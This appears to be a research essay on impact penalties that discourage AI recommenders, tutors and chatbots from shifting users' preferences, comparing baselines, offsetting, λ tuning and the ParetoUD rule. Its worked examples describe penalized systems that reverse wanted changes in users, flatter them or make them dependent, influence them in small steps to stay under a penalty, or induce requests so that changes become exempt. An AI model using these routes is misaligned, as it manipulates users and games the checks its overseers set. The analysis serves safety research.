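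The system can put a vase back on the belt in one movement. To undo the woman's taste for opera, the assistant has to influence her a second time, against a wish she has expressed. Even if it succeeds, she won't be the same as before the course, because she has spent the time and may remember enjoying opera and wonder why she no longer does. The penalty still falls to zero because the distance measure covers only her interest in opera.

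Naiff and Goel point out that an agent can also face this incentive because it had no impact penalty when it acted. This seems likely in practice. A company might run a recommender for years, then add a penalty that compares each user with how she would have been without the recommender. The recommender would immediately have a reason to reverse years of changes, and the penalty would not include any harm the reversal might do.

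### When undoing is wanted

Some changes should be reversed. Suppose a budgeting app shows a man his balance every morning to help him save for a car, and he becomes fixated on checking it. He never asked for the fixation, and it doesn't help him save. The app should probably ease him out of it if it can. The inaction baseline rewards the app for doing so, but if both changes measure 0.4, it would reward the opera assistant just as much for erasing an interest that the woman wanted. The stepwise baseline discourages the app and the assistant equally from reversing anything.

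For physical side effects, Krakovna and colleagues hold that an agent should keep the effects that belong to its objective and may undo the rest. This rule is wrong for some changes in people. Suppose a podcast app recommends a nature programme to fill a gap in a playlist, and the listener takes up birdwatching. Nobody asked for this and it was not part of any task, so under the rule the app may undo it. But she now spends her Sundays birdwatching and would be appalled to learn that the app was trying to stop her.

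In the comments on her forum post, Krakovna, writing as Vika, said that a baseline should encourage an agent to undo any delayed effect, whether it has endangered a pedestrian or startled a pigeon. She relies on the deviation measure to give the pedestrian more weight. This approach works less well for preferences, because the birdwatching and the fixation may be equally large changes. They differ in whether the person, on reflection, would want to keep the change.

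Reversing a change can also do more harm the longer the change has lasted. Naiff and Goel warn about reversing old changes that other people have since relied on. Their warning applies with more force when the change is in a person, because she relies on it herself. After a year, the opera lover may have joined a chorus and made most of her friends there. Removing her interest at step 2 wastes a course, but removing it a year later could make her lose those friends.

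### Two repairs from impact measures

Krakovna's first remedy for unwanted offsetting is to reward every step on which the task remains done. If the assistant earns 5 on each step that the woman's interest is at 0.6, leaving the interest alone brings in 25 − 20 = 5 and undoing it brings in 1. The assistant leaves it alone. (Spreading the original 5 over the five steps is not enough. At 1 per step, the penalty of 4 outweighs the reward and the assistant never teaches.)

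Nobody minds if an agent has an incentive to keep a vase intact, but rewarding an assistant for every step on which a person holds a preference is more troubling, because it gives the assistant an incentive to keep her from ever changing her mind. If she lost interest in opera on her own at step 3, the assistant would lose a net 1 on each later step, so it would have a reason to give up to that much reward to keep her interested. The remedy for offsetting would then produce something close to reward lock-in.

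Her other remedy restarts the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. This works for a course with a single reward at the end. The baseline restarts at 0.6, leaving the interest alone earns 1, and undoing it incurs a further penalty of 4 on each remaining step. But the new baseline includes everything about the person at that moment. If the course also made her anxious, and the assistant didn't address this before collecting the reward, the anxiety becomes part of the baseline and easing it incurs a penalty. The remedy helps even less with a recommender, because a reward for every click would turn its baseline into the stepwise one.

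### Can the causal rule be applied to a mind?

The most precise proposal for telling good offsetting from bad is a causal rule from Lindner and colleagues. Under this rule, the agent may not offset what the goal directly causes (the goal's "children" in the causal graph), but it may offset everything else. Lindner and colleagues were not considering human minds, and applying the rule to one requires deciding where the goal is and what it causes.

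Suppose the goal in the opera course is "she has finished the course", and daily reminders leave her anxious about missing a lesson. The anxiety is a by-product of the teaching, like the open door on the way to the shop, so the rule correctly lets the assistant undo it.

Her interest in opera probably grew during the course and helped her finish it, which makes it a cause of the goal. If she would still have loved opera after dropping out in the last week, then finishing did not produce the interest, and the rule permits the assistant to erase it. A designer could avoid this by naming the interest as the goal, but then the rule would also protect whatever the interest causes, including a habit of spending her rent money on tickets. The rule cannot separate wanted from unwanted consequences when they have the same parent in the graph.

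It is also unclear how far the protection should extend. If "children" covers only direct effects, the assistant could undo the friendships she made through opera. Including everything downstream would protect those friendships, but it would also bar the assistant from repairing any harm the course caused.

The rule starts from a goal, which a recommender lacks because it receives reward throughout its task. Lindner and colleagues suggest only that causal influence diagrams, graphs that show an agent's decisions and rewards alongside other causes, might provide the mathematics for such tasks. If a designer treated each click as a small goal, nearly every change in the user would follow from some click, so the rule would forbid the recommender from undoing it.

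The rule can work for narrow cases, such as the anxiety over reminders, where a side effect clearly comes from the method and not from the result. Applying it more broadly would require a causal graph of a person's tastes, which nobody has.

### Past influence and small steps

The stepwise baseline avoids these difficulties by discouraging all undoing, including repair. If the fixation of the man who checks his balance has moved from 0.2 to 0.6 and λ is 10, the app incurs no further penalty for leaving him as he is, but a penalty of 4 for bringing him back to 0.2. Repair is penalized exactly as much as the original harm, and no reward offsets that penalty. If the designer discovers the fixation and hopes the penalty will correct it, the penalty will instead discourage the correction.

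A further weakness depends on the deviation measure. With absolute distance, one move of 0.4 costs the same as ten moves of 0.04. Many designers prefer squared distance, which is easier to optimize and treats large deviations as disproportionately bad. Combined with a stepwise baseline, it makes gradual change very cheap:

| How the preference moves by 0.4 | Absolute distance | Squared distance |
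|---|---|---|
| One move of 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Ten moves of 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.016 |
| A hundred moves of 0.004 | 0.4 | 0.0016 |

In general, n equal moves incur a total penalty of 0.16/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. A feed that shows someone hundreds of items a day can make many small moves. A system trained this way would learn to influence users slowly, which is also the kind of influence they are least likely to notice. Ignoring any move below some threshold has a similar effect, even with absolute distance, because the system can keep every move under the threshold.

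The inaction baseline does not have this gap, because it measures every step from 0.2, so the small moves add up. Over the ten steps in the middle row, the squared distances total 0.616, and each later step adds another 0.16. A designer who wants squared distance should therefore avoid pairing it with the stepwise baseline.

### Preferences that fade

The discussion so far has assumed that preferences stay where the system puts them, but mathematical models of recommenders differ on whether they do. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), each recommendation makes similar content more appealing to the user who receives it, and users who receive no recommendations keep the preferences they have. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) assumes instead that people have an innate opinion to which they return. A user who keeps clicking drifts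 away from that opinion, while one who gradually uses the platform less drifts back toward it but eventually stops using the platform.

If a change in preference fades on its own, the system has less incentive to undo it. Suppose the woman's interest in opera falls halfway back towards 0.2 at every step unless the assistant acts, and everything else is as before.

| What the assistant does | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
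|---|---|---|
| Teaches, then lets the interest fade | −2.75 | +1 |
| Teaches, then undoes the lesson | +1 | −1 |
| Teaches, then keeps the interest at 0.6 | −15 | −7 |

Under the inaction baseline, undoing the lesson still scores better than leaving her alone, but by 3.75 instead of 16. If undoing it took much effort, the assistant would leave her alone. The difference grows with a longer horizon, because an interest that stays put adds a penalty of 4 at every step, whereas the fading interest never adds more than 8 in total.

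The stepwise baseline looks better here than it did with lasting preferences. Each time the assistant renews a fading interest, it incurs a penalty of 2, because the interest would have kept fading if the assistant had skipped that step. The penalties continue for as long as the assistant keeps renewing the interest. Bob is in this situation in the version where he recovers when left alone, which is why both baselines protected him equally. Unfortunately, the same penalty applies to refresher lessons that a student has asked for.

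*Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) analyses a recommender design that combines fading with a squared penalty. Users' opinions respond to their neighbours, to recommendations and to their own inner beliefs, which act as an anchor. The recommender's objective rewards recommendations that match current opinions. It penalizes extreme opinions, strong recommendations and the squared distance between users' opinions and where those opinions would settle without the recommender.

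That settling point is a kind of inaction baseline, and it still penalizes lasting changes. But it compares the user's current opinion with where it would eventually settle, rather than with where it would be now without the recommender. If a user is at 0.2 and would drift to 0.6 on her own, the recommender is penalized for the gap of 0.4 from the start, although it did nothing to cause it. It can reduce the penalty by moving her toward 0.6 faster. This baseline therefore fails the test for interference whenever opinions have not yet settled. The problem follows from Mariano and Frasca's formula, though they do not discuss it.

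They do prove that anchored opinions are not safe merely because they would return. If the reward for engagement is too large, the best policy can drive opinions away without limit. Their sufficient condition for avoiding this is that the weights on settling-point distance and extremity together exceed

(engagement weight)² / (4 × weight on strong recommendations).

Doubling the reward for engagement therefore requires quadrupling the penalty. In one of the paper's examples, the reward for engagement exactly cancels the penalties, however extreme the user becomes. The best recommender responds to each opinion with another that is more than twice as strong, and the opinions grow without limit.

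### Effects that appear late

Influence on people often takes time to show. Suppose an assistant enrols a user in a stock-picking game to teach her about risk, and earns 5 at step 1. Her appetite for trading stays at 0.2 until step 4, when it jumps to 0.6 and remains there. A warning at step 2 would prevent the jump and costs nothing to give. With λ at 10 and five steps, the totals are:

| Baseline | No warning | Warning |
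|---|---|---|
| Inaction | −3 | 5 |
| Stepwise inaction | 5 | 5 |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | 1 | −3 |

Here, under the inaction baseline, the assistant prevents the change, as the user would want, because it would otherwise be penalized for it at steps 4 and 5. The plain stepwise baseline misses the delayed change, so the assistant has no reason to prefer giving the warning to withholding it.

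Designers add forecasts, called rollouts, to catch such cases, but here the rollouts make the outcome in the last row worse than in the row above it. In this example, an action receives a penalty of 4 if it changes the forecast of her eventual appetite for risk by 0.4. Enrolling her changes the forecast, and so does warning her. The assistant has already received the penalty for enrolling her, so it avoids a second one by not warning her, and her appetite develops. The same problem occurs in the open front door example, with a vase in place of a person's appetite for risk.

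Lindner and colleagues criticize rollouts for a related reason. A rollout assumes that the agent takes one action and then stops, so an agent that jumps can't count on landing properly. The same problem arises in a balanced course on a political question. If the first lesson presents one side and the second the other, a rollout after the first lesson forecasts a student who never hears the reply. Each lesson incurs a penalty for moving the real student's views, even though they end where they began.

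They suggest using the agent's own current policy for the forecast. The first lesson would then incur no penalty, because the forecast would include the second. For the opera course, however, this change removes the advantage of the stepwise baseline. Suppose the penalty compares only where her interest ends up. An assistant that plans to undo the course forecasts no lasting effect from teaching it, so it incurs a penalty of 4 only when it undoes the course. An assistant that leaves the interest alone incurs the same penalty when it teaches. Both end with a score of +1, so keeping the interest scores no better than undoing it.

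Even the inaction baseline catches only effects that appear before the episode ends. If the appetite for trading appeared at step 6, all of these penalties would be zero unless a forecast reached that far. Someone's taste for risk may take years to develop, and most training episodes cover far less time.

### Steering people back under the engagement gap

Carroll and colleagues' measure D differs from a plain distance, so the opera figures do not apply to it directly. With equal weights, the penalized recommender maximizes an item's total value under the user's current, initial and natural preferences. In the simulation, items and preferences are all arrows of length 1. If the recommender could choose the item freely, it would pick the one pointing in the same direction as the sum of the three preference arrows, and its score for that step would be the length of that sum.

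When the initial and natural preferences agree and the current ones are at an angle θ to them, that length is √(5 + 4 cos θ):

| Current preferences | Best score per step |
|---|---|
| Aligned with the baselines | 3 |
| 90° away | √5, about 2.24 |
| Opposite | 1 |

The recommender therefore gains by steering people back. For example, the sports fan now cares only about politics, 90° away from her old taste. The most the recommender can earn from her in a single step is 2.24, by showing her mostly sport with some politics in it. Showing her only football earns 2. If five steps of football were enough to restore her old taste, the recommender would lose at most 1.2 during those steps, then gain 0.76 on every later step, recovering the loss within two. The calculation is the same even if she had asked to learn about politics.

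This incentive comes entirely from the penalty. Without the penalty, a recommender with a free choice of items can score 1 per step by matching the user's taste, whatever it is. The strength of the incentive depends on the weight given to the baselines. The next table rescales the scores so that the weights add up to 1 and shows what the recommender gains per step by bringing the user back from 90° away.

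| Share of weight on the baselines | Gain from steering her back |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One third | 0.25 |
| One half | 0.29 |
| Two thirds (the experiments) | 0.25 |
| All | 0 |

A moderate penalty gives the system the strongest incentive to change a user's preferences. The incentive disappears when the penalty has full weight, because the score no longer depends on the user's current preferences. In a real system, those preferences would still affect the score indirectly, because the user picks the items.

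Because D can be negative, a recommender also has an easier way to lower the total penalty. It can cancel the penalty for an election article by getting the former sports fan to watch a football match she no longer enjoys, without changing her preferences.

When the two baselines differ, the recommender has an incentive to steer a user's preferences to a point between them. If initial preferences are at 130° and natural ones at 80°, roughly as in the simulation, a freely chosen item scores highest when the user's current preferences are at 105°. It scores 2.81 there, compared with 2.75 at either baseline. The difference is small, but it rewards the recommender for keeping people at a taste they neither started with nor would have developed on their own.

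These results follow from Carroll and colleagues' objective, assuming free choice, but their paper does not state them. Scores in their experiments were lower because the recommender chose slates rather than single items. The users' uneven reliability created a separate incentive for the recommender to shift their preferences.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a system offset a change in preferences. Carroll and colleagues' results for a penalized recommender fit the calculation above, but the penalty applied from the first step, so the recommender had no earlier shift to reverse. Mariano and Frasca's *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) has the same limitation, because its 20 simulated users start with opinions within 0.1 of their inner beliefs on all three topics.

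A small change to the circular simulation would test this directly. A researcher could let the unpenalized long-run recommender drive users towards 270°, then switch them to a penalized recommender that keeps the original baselines. The free-choice formula gives a value of about 0.89 per step for a user at 270° and about 2.81 for one at 105°, so the new recommender should try to bring users back. But users' choices are more reliable near 270°, which would favour keeping them there. The experiment would show which effect is stronger.

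## Can the penalty allow teaching, therapy and other wanted change?

A preference-shift penalty applies to any departure from the baseline, including changes that teachers and therapists try to bring about. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main reason to build an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. A penalized assistant or chatbot will help someone only if its reward for helping exceeds the penalty for changing her, and the penalty is no smaller when the change is good for her.

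### Size and worth

Lindner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chemical plant run by an AI system. The system earns reward for producing quickly, minus a penalty for the mass of waste the plant releases compared with an idle plant. Several reactions make the product, each with different waste. The penalty favors the reaction with the least waste by mass, even if that waste is mostly toxic and another reaction would release more waste in the form of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help, because the plant shuts down if λ is high and may release poison if it is lower.

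Good and bad changes in people can also be about the same size. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued for or against the theory. On a 100-point scale, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size was not statistically significant. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so a penalty proportional to the change would penalize misleading people and correcting them almost equally. A squared penalty might even penalize correction more, because belief shifted by at least 40 points in 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

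In a later experiment, the researchers told the ordinary version of the model to use only accurate arguments. The model then raised belief in a theory by only 4.6 points when it argued for it, but still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against it. Restricting how the model argued therefore separated the two kinds of change much better than limiting the size of the changes could have.

A penalty on the size of a change also discourages good changes that nobody planned. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the plant's system found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, the penalty would discourage the system from using it. If a language app's lessons happened to make a shy man more sociable, the app would lose reward for it.

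A designer could give each kind of change its own weight, for instance by heavily penalizing a growing interest in gambling but not a growing interest in opera. Some impact measures already allow such weights. But the designer would then again have to list the possible changes and rate them in advance.

One defence of measuring only the size of a change is that people agree about size more easily than about whether the change is good. Naiff and Goel observe that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was high-impact, though not that it was good. A priest and an atheist could agree that a religious conversion is a large change. Size is therefore a reasonable signal that a person should look at what the system is doing, a use that Lindner and colleagues suggest for impact measures in general, but it is a poor guide to whether the system should go ahead.

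### Finding a usable λ

Suppose a tutoring system is rewarded according to how satisfied a student is. It can explain the subject well, which changes her interests a lot, flatter her, which makes her slightly more reliant on praise, or make her depend on the system for every decision. The numbers in the table are invented, and the last three columns give the reward minus λ times the shift.

| What the tutor does | Reward | Shift | λ = 2 | λ = 8 | λ = 40 |
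|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flatters her | 3 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 | −1 |
| Explains the subject | 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | −15 |
| Makes her dependent | 9 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 1.8 | −27 |

No value of λ makes explaining the best choice. Below 7.5 the tutor makes the student dependent, between 7.5 and 30 it flatters her, and above 30 it does nothing. If dependence were not an option, explaining would score highest at any λ below 5. But a designer who started with a high λ and lowered it until the tutor did something would reach flattery first, and might stop there because the student seemed satisfied.

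A budget like the one Kanwal and Tran propose does better in this example. If the tutor must commit to one method and keep the shift within 0.5, explaining scores highest. The designer would still need to know that 0.5 was the right limit, and the same budget would allow a harmful shift of 0.5 that satisfied the student more.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warn that a designer who lowers λ step by step can skip the safe range, and that there may be no safe range. If people can tell that the system did anything, they may discuss it, and the news may affect economic policy or later AI development. A system that foresees this has to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

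Armstrong and Levinstein also want to limit the total task reward, so that the system can't accept a large penalty for an even larger gain. This would help in the version of Bob's example where no fixed λ works for every horizon, because he never recovers and the stepwise baseline penalizes his conversion only once. If the total task reward could never exceed 200, a λ of 200 would protect him over any horizon. But a recommender that earns reward for every click has no such limit, and a therapy chatbot with one would have no reason to keep helping once it reached it.

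### Does every conversation change people?

Lindner and colleagues use the term "inaction incentive" for cases where any penalty heavy enough to prevent damage also stops the agent from acting. An agent that changes the weather just by moving would have this problem. They say it matters most when the environment is sensitive to actions the agent needs for many tasks, such as moving. Sensitivity to rare actions, such as firing a weapon, is less of a problem because the agent can usually work without them. A chatbot's most common action is saying something, so its inaction incentive depends on how much its words change people.

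Asking people what they want can change their answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favored a medical treatment more when researchers described its results in terms of survival instead of deaths, although the odds were the same. They also cite studies in which people often valued an option more after choosing it over another, especially if they had no firm preference before. An assistant that asks a user to choose between two hobbies may therefore influence her before it recommends anything.

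Attempts to persuade have larger effects. According to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), earlier research found that conversations with AI could move attitudes by 10 percentage points or more. But people who talked with an AI about an unrelated topic showed almost no change in belief in earlier studies, which is why Costello and colleagues, who used the same method, left out a control group. Conversations may therefore change people mainly on the subject being discussed. If so, an assistant that books flights could work under a fairly heavy penalty, but a tutor or therapist could not, because the penalty would apply to the very changes they are meant to produce.

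The problem gets worse as systems improve. Lindner and colleagues note that the incentive to do nothing is strongest for agents that predict the consequences of their actions in detail. A chatbot with a crude model of its user might predict no effect from choosing one word over another, while one with an excellent model would predict many small preference shifts and be penalized for all of them.

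Armstrong and Levinstein proposed the remedy of comparing probabilities instead of exact histories. In their example, an AI system makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He eats apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for the candidate who wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but Armstrong and Levinstein think it should count as low impact because nobody could have predicted the effect's direction.

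Comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without an assistant, instead of the two histories, would remove some of the penalty for talking to people. Suppose small accidents decide whether a teenager takes up the guitar or the drums, and each is equally likely with or without the assistant. If he takes up the guitar but would have taken up the drums without the assistant, comparing the histories counts a complete change of taste, even though the probabilities are the same. The penalty would still apply to successful teaching, because a good teacher's effects are predictable. If a course raises a woman's chance of coming to enjoy opera from 10% to 80%, the probabilities differ by 70 percentage points, and a better course would make them differ by even more.

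### Forbidding all influence

The strictest version of the penalty allows no trade between reward and influence. This is the rule under which a system may maximize a person's current scores only if her preferences develop exactly as they would under inaction. Carroll and colleagues call it the constrained real-time reward objective:

maximize E[Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t)] over policies π with P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

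The system can then no longer gain by making her easier to please, but in most of the paper's examples the only optimal choice is to do nothing. The rule allows help that doesn't affect what a person wants, such as finding a cheaper flight to a city she has already chosen. It doesn't allow teaching, because even a lesson that she and everyone else would welcome changes the probabilities.

A softer version could apply a fixed penalty whenever the probabilities differ at all. But if every possible reply makes some difference, all replies get the same penalty, and it won't deter a chatbot from choosing a manipulative reply over a kind one. The wiki entry *low impact* explains that impact measures in general can fail this way, because when all actions receive the maximum penalty, the penalty no longer affects which one the agent chooses.

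The strict rule also has a loophole. The student in the earlier example has a 30% chance of becoming a vegetarian if her recipe app does nothing. The app could persuade her with a probability of 30% and dissuade her otherwise, timing the change to match. The probabilities would stay the same, but the app would be deciding what she wants. It could even persuade her only when vegetables were on sale, if that happened 30% of the time and earned the app more reward.

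### Influence that every version of a person accepts

Carroll and colleagues propose an alternative called ParetoUD, which permits influence under a condition. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy π has this property if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ.

EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward of policy π when the person in cognitive state θ scores every step, including steps at which she would be in another state. A state is reachable if at least one of the system's policies could bring it about. So every version of the person that the system could produce has to rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good for every version and better for at least one.

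This test doesn't depend on the size of the change, and the designer doesn't need a λ. The scores of different versions don't need a common scale either, because each version only compares one policy with another.

The paper's example of permitted influence is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can either persuade Taylor to pursue one of these careers or do nothing. Taylor would end up preferring whichever career they had taken up, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore recommend either career, although a career can change a person enormously. The rule doesn't determine which one to recommend. Carroll and colleagues suggest that later work could borrow methods from voting theory to choose fairly between the versions of Taylor.

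ParetoUD can also allow unpleasant lessons, most easily when the student already wants the result. Suppose a boy finds piano practice dull and scores each of four lessons at −1, but scores being able to play at 10. Doing nothing scores 0, so the course is worth 6 to him now. If he would enjoy the lessons once he became keen, his keen self would approve too. But if he scored being able to play at only 2, the course would be worth −2 to him now, and the tutor would have to leave him alone even if he would later have been grateful for the lessons.

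ParetoUD again permits only inaction when versions of a person disagree more deeply. It protects natural Bob from conspiracy theories because he objects to them. It also stops the personal trainer from ever encouraging Diana to exercise, because she objects when she is tired. A therapy chatbot could not question Charlie's unhealthy habits of thought if he would rate being questioned lower than being left alone. An assistant could not talk a man out of gambling if he was about to become a gambler who would rather gamble.

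A version of the boy can have a veto even if it never exists. If a tutor were persuasive enough to make him hate music, the version of him that hates music would be reachable and would probably reject the piano course. A more persuasive system therefore tends to have fewer permitted policies, even if it would never misuse its persuasiveness. This rule would restrict the most capable teachers most, though some caution about a very persuasive system seems right.

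Because Diana's example is mathematically identical to Bob's, any rule based only on these scores that leaves Bob alone also leaves Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the system should protect Bob and encourage Diana, the designer needs information that the scores leave out. A more complete description of the two people could in principle supply it, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could collect everything relevant, especially for a system that must handle any subject a user might raise.

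ParetoUD can also approve influence that leaves someone worse off by his own account. For example, it lets an AI system frighten the man who drinks too little water. His original self approves because he ends up drinking the two units he wanted, and his anxious self also prefers two units to one because two is closer to his new target. The policy passes even though he now scores his day lower than before, because each version of him judges only how much water he drinks, not the change from calm to anxious.

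### Preferences about one's own preferences

The man with the water might have objected to becoming anxious if asked. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. Kanwal and Tran count such higher-order preferences, which concern the motives that should guide a person, among that person's longer-term commitments. The mathematics in the 2024 paper can represent these preferences only indirectly, through the scores people give to actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score changes from one set of preferences to another. A smoker could then score losing the craving positively, and the man with the water could score his new anxiety negatively.

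A simpler approach is to exempt any change that a person asks for. Armstrong and Levinstein worked out a similar exemption for physical impact. They imagine an AI system that gives stock market advice. If its owners' fortune grows tenfold within a year, they announce that the advice was good. The penalty then compares two worlds in which the owners make this announcement. In one, the system was on. In the other, it was off and the owners made a lucky guess. Getting rich adds no penalty because it happens in both worlds, but any other large effect does.

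For the woman who wants to enjoy opera, let A be her statement a year later that she now does. The penalty would be the distance between

P(her other preferences | assistant, A) and P(her other preferences | no assistant, A).

The penalty compares the woman with how she would have been if she had come to love opera without the assistant. Her new interest adds no penalty, so the assistant has no reason to undo it. Ordinary consequences of loving opera, such as making friends in a chorus, add none either, because they would occur in both cases. Unusual anxiety or a habit of spending her rent money on tickets would add a penalty.

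Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the exempted event must not be too unlikely without the system. This seriously limits the exemption's use in therapy. Someone who overcomes a severe addiction without help may have done so after a religious conversion or a grave illness. A baseline built from such cases would include those upheavals, so a therapist that helped a patient recover without them would be penalized for the difference. Armstrong and Levinstein also discuss exempting everything in a system's messages, but the penalty then offers no protection against their content.

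Exempting requested changes also gives the system a reason to induce requests. In the tutoring example, flattery was the best choice when λ was 8, with a score of 2.2. Suppose that a little flattery, which causes a shift of 0.1, would lead the student to ask the tutor to guide all her decisions. The much larger shift into dependence would then be exempt, so the tutor would be penalized only for the flattery and would score 9 − 0.8 = 8.2.

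People also change their requests. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant earns reward for her future satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health until she makes the second request. A penalty that exempts whatever she asks for would then allow the result. Honoring only her first request would prevent this, but it would also bind her if she had changed her mind for good reasons.

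The conspiracy experiment gives some reason to worry about approval. People who talked with a model that argued for their conspiracy theory rated its arguments as stronger, and the model as more collaborative, than people who heard the opposite case. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37. Costello and colleagues think this may be because the model supported something the participants already half believed. The differences were small, but they suggest that a misleading system would get permission at least as easily as an honest one.

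Designers could accept only requests that people made before they started using the system. This works for someone who already knows she wants to learn Spanish or stop smoking. But a patient often starts therapy without knowing what needs to change, and Charlie's first request might have been for help defending his unhealthy habits.

Another option is to ask people to confirm a change after they have heard the other side. After the model misled people in the conspiracy experiment, the researchers told them what it had done, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. That is encouraging, but the correction came straight after a single conversation, and the false claims were easy to identify. Correction may work less well for someone who has relied on the same companion chatbot for years, or for a change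 in taste that involved no false claims.

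## Can the baseline be estimated for real people?

To penalize a recommender for changing a reader's preferences, a designer has to know what the reader wants now and what she would want now if the recommender had left her alone, which are called her natural preferences. Her clicks give some evidence of her current preferences, but her natural preferences leave no trace because they belong to a history that never happened. Carroll and colleagues could look up both in their main simulation because they had written the rules by which the users changed, but a company has only logs of what its users did.

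### From clicks to a missing history

Carroll and colleagues also developed a method that uses only what a recommender already records, namely the slates it showed each user and the items she picked:

1. **Learn how preferences change.** A neural network reads a user's past slates and choices and outputs probabilities for her preferences at the next step. A fixed choice rule combines these with the next slate to predict what she will pick. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices, so nobody has to observe a preference.
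2. **Infer where she started.** A second network works backwards from her later slates and choices to her preferences at the first visit.
3. **Roll her forward under the safe policy.** A third network starts from that estimate and receives slates from the random recommender. It simulates a choice, adds it to her imagined history, predicts her next preferences and repeats. The average over many runs is the estimate of her natural preferences.
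4. **Compare.** The designer calculates the penalty D from her estimated current and natural preferences.

The second step uses Bayes' rule to combine her first choice with the later ones:

P(u_0 | all choices) ∝ P(x_0 | s_0, u_0) · P(u_0 | later choices)

Suppose a reader's clicks after months of political recommendations suggest only a 30% chance that she arrived as a sports fan. Her first click was on a football article, from a slate split evenly between sports and politics. If, under the choice rule, a sports fan picks football 80% of the time and a politics fan 20%, the chance that she started as a sports fan rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%.

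The third network can't be trained on the other history because no record of it exists. Carroll and colleagues instead train it to reconstruct each user's real history from her estimated starting point, hoping that what it learns carries over to slates she never saw. The method also recovers only her preferences, not the rest of her state of mind. In their simulation, users' tastes depend partly on what they expect the feed to show, so two people with the same tastes but different expectations would develop different tastes over time, yet the method would give them the same starting point.

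In the penalty experiments, a model output natural preferences for the whole user base directly, without simulating anyone's choices. This was possible because the random recommender offers the same mix at every step. A separate test checked the counterfactual network user by user, by rerunning each simulated user with the random recommender. This network did somewhat worse than the networks for the other tasks, which Carroll and colleagues attribute to errors in the estimated starting point and to the change of recommender.

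### The rule that links wanting to choosing

The whole method depends on the choice rule, which the designer has to supply. In the experiments, it was the same rule that governed the simulated users, in which β sets how consistently people pick what they like. Carroll and colleagues assume that the form of this rule is known because inferring from clicks both what a user wants and how her wants turn into clicks would involve too many unknowns. General algorithms exist for learning both together, but the one they consider works only if preferences change linearly and the designer knows how many dimensions a user's state of mind has. They note that the earlier work on preference shifts that they know of assumed even more, namely that the designer knows all the rules by which preferences change.

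Even a correct rule may not settle what someone wants. Take three readers who must each choose between a sports article and a political one:

| Reader | Value of sport | Value of politics | β | Odds of picking sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes sport, fairly consistent | 1 | 0 | 2 | 7.4 to 1 |
| Likes sport more, less consistent | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| Dislikes both | −1 | −2 | 2 | 7.4 to 1 |

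The readers' clicks look identical because the odds of choosing one article over another depend only on β times the difference in value. A recommender could turn the first reader into the third by making everything on the site worth 2 less to her, and her choices between articles would not show the change. An option to pick nothing would help, since the third reader would use it often. The simulation rules these cases out by giving every preference list a length of 1 and fixing β for each direction of taste. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that several beliefs about a user's preferences can predict the same choices. They say this caused no trouble in their experiments, where the form they chose for the network's output led it towards good answers.

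They also tested what happens when the designer gets the rule wrong. With the wrong values of β, the network still predicted preferences almost as well as exact inference with the true rules, though larger errors in β made its predictions worse. Worse rules also predicted held-out choices less well, so a company could compare several rules and keep the best predictor. But this comparison can't distinguish the three readers in the table, because all three predict the same choices.

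Real people's clicks also may not express their preferences at all. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a randomized experiment on Twitter, whose algorithm ranked posts by expected engagement. Compared with a newest-first feed, the algorithm amplified angry content hostile to the other political side, yet users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. A choice rule that treats engagement as liking would infer that these users like hostile political content, and a penalty based on that rule would protect this inferred preference.

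### How far off were the estimates?

Carroll and colleagues trained long-run recommenders on the learned model instead of the simulated users, then scored them twice, once with the model's estimates and once with the true rules. The score is the sum of engagement under current, initial and natural preferences. The model estimated 7.17 for the unpenalized recommender, whose true score was 3.36, and 15.15 for the penalized one, whose true score was 15.52. The model therefore ranked the two correctly, but this was not a demanding test because their true scores were 12 points apart.

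Nearly all of the error for the unpenalized recommender came from natural preferences. The model thought that users' natural selves would have valued the picked items at 1.48 in total, when the true value was −1.83. Subtracting each natural score from the matching current score gives D, the quantity that a penalty would use:

| Long-run recommender | Estimated D from natural | True D from natural |
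|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the users | 3.53 | 8.58 |
| No penalty, trained on the model | 5.01 | 8.23 |
| Penalty, trained on the users | 1.54 | 0.71 |
| Penalty, trained on the model | 1.37 | 1.05 |

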